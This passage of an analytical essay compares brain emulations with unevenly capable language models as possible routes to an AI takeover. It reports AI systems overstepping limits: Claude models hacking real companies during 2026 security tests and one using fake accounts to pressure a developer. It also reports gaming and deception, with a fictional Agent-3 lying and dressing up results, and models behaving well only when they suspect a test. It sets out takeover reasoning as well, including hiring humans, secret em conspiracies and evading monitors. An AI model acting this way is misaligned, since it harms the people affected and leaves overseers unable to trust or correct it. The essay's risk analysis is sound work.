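Laws could slow the spread of ems in much the same way. Nobody has decided whether a surgeon's em would inherit her licence, who would be liable for its mistakes, or whether a company could own it. If courts gave ems the right to refuse work or to keep running after a job ended, employers could not copy them as freely or as cheaply as Hanson assumes. Ems that designed new drugs would still have to wait for human trials.

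Employers would also need to trust that the copying had worked. To look for defects that appear slowly, they could run an em at a thousand times human speed, putting it through ten years of simulated office work in under four days. The simulation would have to contain convincing colleagues and customers, who might have to be ems themselves. Once one copy had passed, employers could trust identical copies without repeating the test, though a defect discovered later would make them doubt every copy.

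Physical capital may be the hardest limit to get around. Jones and Tonetti start their simulation with buildings, machines and other capital worth 2.5 years of output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. If an economy of brain emulations had the same ratio of capital to output and invested everything it produced, it would grow by about 35 percent a year and double in about two years. To double every month, it would have to produce about 21 times as much per year from each dollar of capital.

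Ems could close part of that gap by running factories day and night and designing better machines. They would also need fewer houses and roads than people do. But they would need chips and electricity, and if a chip factory took three years to build, the economy would double 36 times at Hanson's growth rate before the factory opened. To sustain that rate, ems would have to build such factories in weeks.

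## What each profile implies for an AI takeover

The weaknesses that slow the spread of language models might also keep them from seizing power. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A takeover requires many abilities together, such as breaking into computers, raising money, winning people over, planning in secret for months and keeping the electricity on afterwards.
2. The weakest of these abilities limits the whole attempt.
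3. Language models are weak in at least one of them.

If all three are true, language models can't take over while they are jagged. Morris and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that a highly jagged system may be a specialist that needs people to carry out any complicated plan across several fields, which arguably makes it less likely to escape control than a smoother system. They have not tested the idea.

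### Jagged does not mean weak

The premises support only a narrower conclusion, that language models can't take over while they are too weak in some necessary ability. A system could match a competent professional at everything a takeover requires and be a thousand times better than anyone at finding flaws in software. It would be extremely jagged, yet it would lack nothing it needs. The third premise is true today, but developers are working on each of those weaknesses because customers will pay to have them fixed.

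A jagged system could also be more dangerous than an em when it acquires the last ability it needs for a takeover. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains why with the example of self-driving cars, which need a minimum level of many skills before anyone lets them drive alone. By the time a car has all those skills, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Similarly, the first language model with every ability needed for a takeover would probably be far beyond human level in several of them, while an em with the same abilities would be about as capable as a person.

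AI Impacts doubts that this pattern often causes sudden jumps, because people can use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job. Drivers used computers for navigation long before computers could steer. This argument is less reassuring for takeovers, because few people would knowingly do the part that an AI system can't. But companies will put most of a model's strengths to ordinary use first, so those strengths should not be a complete surprise.

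Steady improvement can still produce a sudden change in what is possible. A boat can get slightly better every year and still not reach the next island, until one year it does. AI Impacts replies that when crossing such a threshold is very valuable, people spend more and more to get there, so the net benefit rises gradually. That reply works for products, but nobody sells the ability to take over the world, so no market would make that ability arrive gradually.

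### Getting a missing ability from someone else

The second premise is the weakest, because a system can sometimes use one ability to obtain another. Suppose a plan has five steps, and a model has a 90 percent chance of success at each of the first four and a 5 percent chance at the last. The whole plan has about a 3 percent chance of success. If the model can pay someone who has a 60 percent chance of success at the last step, the plan's chance rises to about 39 percent.

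Hiring help has its own risks, because making many attempts compensates for a weak ability only when failures go unnoticed. Suppose a model can persuade only one person in 200 to do something plainly wrong. If it writes to 1,000 people, it has a 99 percent chance of persuading at least one. But if one in 100 of those who refuse tells the police, the chance that nobody reports it is about one in 22,000.

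Some abilities are also easier to hire than others. A person can carry a box or plug in a cable believing it is an ordinary job, but someone who supplies judgement, for example about which general is likely to change sides, has to know the plan. A model's lack of hands is therefore a smaller obstacle to a takeover than its poor judgement. A person who wanted power could willingly supply the missing judgement, though at first this would be a human coup with AI's help.

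Tools can fill other gaps in a language model's abilities, though notes and search programs would be a poor substitute for memory in a secret plan that takes months. A model could also do research that improves its successors until they have none of these gaps.

### Skill without judgement in the 2026 security tests

Tests of hacking skill in 2026 gave a real example of a strong ability next to a weak one. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth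 case and reports that a search of about 481 million further records found no others as serious.

The models were skilled enough to get into real companies' systems, but they discounted evidence that the companies were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed its own security practices and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Morris and colleagues had called this kind of danger the "Golem Problem" in January: a system has superhuman skill in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely.

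The first three incidents involved only six runs, according to TechSpot, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to how a model will behave online, because most of the runs presumably never reached the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as it normally did then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 11 to 35 percent. In all these tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public models.

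XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving harmful code. This counts against the second premise, since the model needed a person's approval and tried to get it by deception. But the model was still working on the exercise, so the incident is better evidence that models will manipulate people to finish a task than that they will try to gain power.

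In July, Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases. The most recent was the only one in which a model recognised that its target was real and stopped without prompting, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. Newer models also behaved better when Anthropic and the Institute investigated the British incident. Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models noticed they were being tested.

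A model that can't distinguish a real company from a practice network may attack the company by mistake. Repairing this weakness makes such accidents less likely, but it also makes good test results less reassuring, because a model that can tell the difference could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

### Ems as conspirators

Ems could take over despite their human weaknesses. People have staged coups with ordinary human abilities, and a good em would have all of those. Its motives would also be human, which should make them easier to understand than a language model's, but they could include ambition and resentment.

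At first, ems would surpass people only in speed and number, but speed alone would be a large advantage. Ems that run a thousand times faster than people would have about seven years of their own time to plot a takeover between six on a Friday evening and the start of work on Monday.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argued that copies could also cooperate far better than separate people. It used "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The group's leaders could test copies of an em in staged situations, inspect the software, and save a version whose loyalty they trusted. They could then start as many copies of that version as they needed and replace each one after a short period of work, before experience changed its values. Billions of these copies could staff an army, a police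 force and a civil service, with enough left over to watch every resident.

Identical copies could keep a plot secret more easily than separate conspirators. If 100 conspirators each independently have a 2 percent chance of betraying the plan, the probability that it stays secret is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13 percent. If 100 identical copies would all make the same choice, the probability is 98 percent. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because their experiences would differ. Copying would also help owners, since an owner who finds one disloyal copy learns something about the others. But an em, like a language model, might guess that a convenient opportunity to betray its employer was a test.

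Copies could also make deterrence less effective. Shulman imagined a war in which striking first destroys the enemy but the attacker loses 90 percent of its population. People would find that loss unbearable, but a superorganism could treat it as routine and replace its members. He thought the copies' loyalty could also make treaties easier to enforce. Rival states could form joint inspection teams from their own trusted copies and regularly restore the inspectors to saved versions, so they would not take military secrets home.

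Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias). He observed that a team or firm shares values much more fully than a nation does, and that even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Copies that are constantly replaced can't build on what they learn, so they should lose business to ems that specialise. He also thought that property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits Shulman described. He agreed that copies of one well-trained worker would cooperate a little better than strangers.

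Hanson's point about learning is strong for companies that compete for years but weaker for a coup, which may last only a weekend and needs soldiers to obey more than to innovate. Contracts also protect people only if someone outside the conspiracy enforces them, so Shulman's scenario is most worrying if copies of a few people make up the police.

Hanson's main reassurance is competition. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he accepts that some AI-run ventures would occasionally suffer something like a coup, but he thinks humans as a whole will be fine if each venture is only a small part of the world. If his thousand or so clans of copies were equally large, a conspiracy of ten clans would include only about 1 percent of emulations. The critic replies that a superintelligent system could build its own economy and would not have to compete in ours. Hanson answered in the comments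 that an AI's eventual superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth.

For ems, Hanson's argument is more convincing than the critic's. The first ems would be no cleverer than the people around them and would soon have rivals with the same abilities. The critic's case is stronger for a system that can rapidly improve itself, which language models might do and ems would find difficult.

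How dangerous ems would be also depends on when they arrive. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that sooner is probably safer, because slower computers would make the change more gradual. A conspirator with $10 million could run ten ems for a year if each cost $1 million, but ten thousand if each cost $1,000. Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them might be safer, because more ems would then start at once. A larger first generation would presumably contain more rivals.

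Eckersley and Sandberg considered computer security at least as important. They think emulation is comparatively safe if computing time is hard to steal. An em that steals computing time can use it to run more ems, each with a full set of human abilities, while a language model that does the same gets more copies with the same gaps.

Ems would also be physically vulnerable. Hanson expects them to crowd into a few enormous cities, and Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few big bombs could then kill nearly all of them. Ems might not stay the most capable minds for long. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that a world of ems would not be stable, though ems might help build safer kinds of AI.

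### A dangerous strength before the defences

A language model might reach decisive power in a single dangerous field before anyone has prepared for it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a sudden improvement in finding software flaws, which could put power grids or banks at risk before their defences improve. Similarly, in the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the fictional model Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond.

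Hacking alone would more easily cause a disaster than a takeover. A model that shut down the power grid would also cut off its own data centres, unless it had somewhere else to run. To keep control, it would have to decide which systems to leave alone, respond to people's countermeasures and get broken equipment repaired. In *AI 2027*, the safety team finds that Agent-2 could copy itself onto hacked servers and avoid detection, but doubts how well it would do over the following weeks. Poor long-term judgement and dependence on human repair crews are therefore the main obstacles to a takeover by such a model.

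Defenders can use the same models, but a jagged model helps attackers more when it is good at finding flaws and people still have to repair them. Suppose a new model finds 100 flaws a week in a bank's software, and the bank's programmers can safely repair 20. If the developer gives the bank the model ten weeks before anyone else, the bank will have found 1,000 flaws and repaired 200. Attackers who then get the model can look for the other 800. If the programmers could repair 100 a week, none of those flaws would remain.

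Toner argues that if AI improves unevenly, its dangerous abilities could arrive before its ability to strengthen defences against hackers and engineered diseases. People therefore can't rely on waiting for better models, as they could if AI improved evenly. She wants them to push defensive uses and automated safety research as hard as they can now, so that these become some of AI's strengths.

### Research that removes the weaknesses

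A model that is good enough at AI research would not need to be good at anything else yet. *AI 2027* describes such a case, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its models mainly to speed up its own research. Agent-1 knows more facts than any person but is bad at even simple long tasks, and *AI 2027* compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human engineers at running experiments, but only as good as the company's 25th-percentile scientist at deciding which experiments to run.

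Agent-3 can do any coding task. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Research speeds up only fourfold, because judgement and other bottlenecks limit it. But OpenBrain can now quickly create exercises that train the weak skills, including judgement about research and cooperation among thousands of copies. It gives the copies computers and an open research problem, and scores them higher for more impressive progress.

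Poor judgement is the main obstacle on this route, and the scenario's solution requires a way to recognise good judgement. The scenario assumes that models will by then be good at assessing work that has no clear right answer. In 2026 they were not yet reliable at this, as shown by the AI judge that overrated GPT-5.5's freelance work. A model trained to impress such a judge might learn to produce work that only looks good. In the scenario, Agent-3 sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting.

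Faster research leads to a takeover only if the resulting system has goals that people would reject and people fail to notice those goals. In the scenario, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. After training, they catch it lying less often, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. OpenBrain uses the older Agent-2 to help monitor it. Toner thinks using some AI systems to restrain others is more likely to work if AI stays jagged and people remain part of the work.

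When *AI 2027* came out, its writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that adding detail makes any story less likely to come true. The general mechanism could be right even if most of the events are wrong. AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies.

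The route is dangerous partly because the rest of society might change little beforehand. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces extremely capable systems. Governments would have to deal with these systems using roughly the institutions they have now. If AI transformed the economy first, governments would have some practice with capable agents, though they might also face mass unemployment and new concentrations of wealth.

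Forethought doubts that the silent version is the most likely, because existing models seem close to causing other large changes. It also argues that people can influence the order in which changes arrive, for example by speeding up tools that help governments coordinate so that these come before superintelligence.

### Power handed over task by task

People could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. A government that let its population starve would therefore ruin itself. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century.

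If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers lose the income that gave them power as customers, and their strikes no longer hurt employers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insist on careful human oversight fall behind those that don't, and successful AI companies can spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may stay rich but no longer have much say in what the economy does. In the worse outcome, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

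Whether this is a takeover depends on what people wanted. Managers hand over each task willingly, but the overall result could be one that nearly everyone would have refused.

The first premise of the reassuring argument fails here, because no single system needs every ability. One model could set an insurer's prices while another advises a minister, even if each is useless at the other's job. The obstacle to a takeover is the necessary work that people still do. If data centres need human electricians, the electricians can stop the economy by staying at home, but a translator whose work a model has taken over can't. Jagged AI may therefore leave people with a lot of bargaining power but concentrate it in a few occupations.

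*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If models never learn to do the electricians' work or to make difficult decisions, the handover could stop while people still have a great deal of influence.

Ems with good bodies would remove this obstacle, since they could replace the electricians as well as the translators. Living workers could lose their wages and their ability to strike, even if some people said that humans were still in charge because ems are copies of humans. Hanson expects people to be all right in such a world, but they would depend on ems continuing to respect their property.

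### What to watch for

| Path to a takeover | Possible warning sign | Why people might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A coup by ems | Copies of a few people fill the police, the army or data centre security | Fast ems could plan it over a weekend |
| Strength in one dangerous field | Models find flaws faster than people can repair them | The strongest model may be secret |
| AI research first | Models get better at choosing research, not only at carrying it out | The improvement may happen inside one company |
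| Gradual handover | People's share of income and decisions keeps falling | The economy may be booming |

Brain research would give more warning of ems than tests of ability, which would show little until the first good em arrived with nearly all its abilities. An early em that couldn't form memories would be bad at conspiring, so the discovery of how to make ems learn would be an important warning sign. After that, the number of independent groups that owned ems would matter more than how clever the ems were.

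Morris and colleagues recommend watching both the highest and lowest abilities of language models. Someone who tracks only the lowest could miss a sudden improvement in hacking, while tracking only dangerous skills could mean missing improvements in planning and general reasoning, which most complicated attacks also require. The jaggedness index would be a poor alarm by itself because it falls both when a model's weakest ability improves, which makes a takeover easier, and when its best ability gets worse.

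A system with uneven abilities would probably make some clumsy takeover attempts before a successful one, and the 2026 incidents show that a model can do serious damage while badly misjudging its situation. These failures are useful warnings only if developers fix their cause. If training only teaches a model to behave well when it suspects a test, the failures will stop without the model becoming any less dangerous.

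A gradual handover might not produce any incident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a process with many AI systems and no single defining event, so much of the work of managing it would have to happen after companies have adopted AI. Companies can measure whether people could still take a task back. For example, an insurer could switch off its AI agents for a week each year and see whether its staff can still settle the claims.
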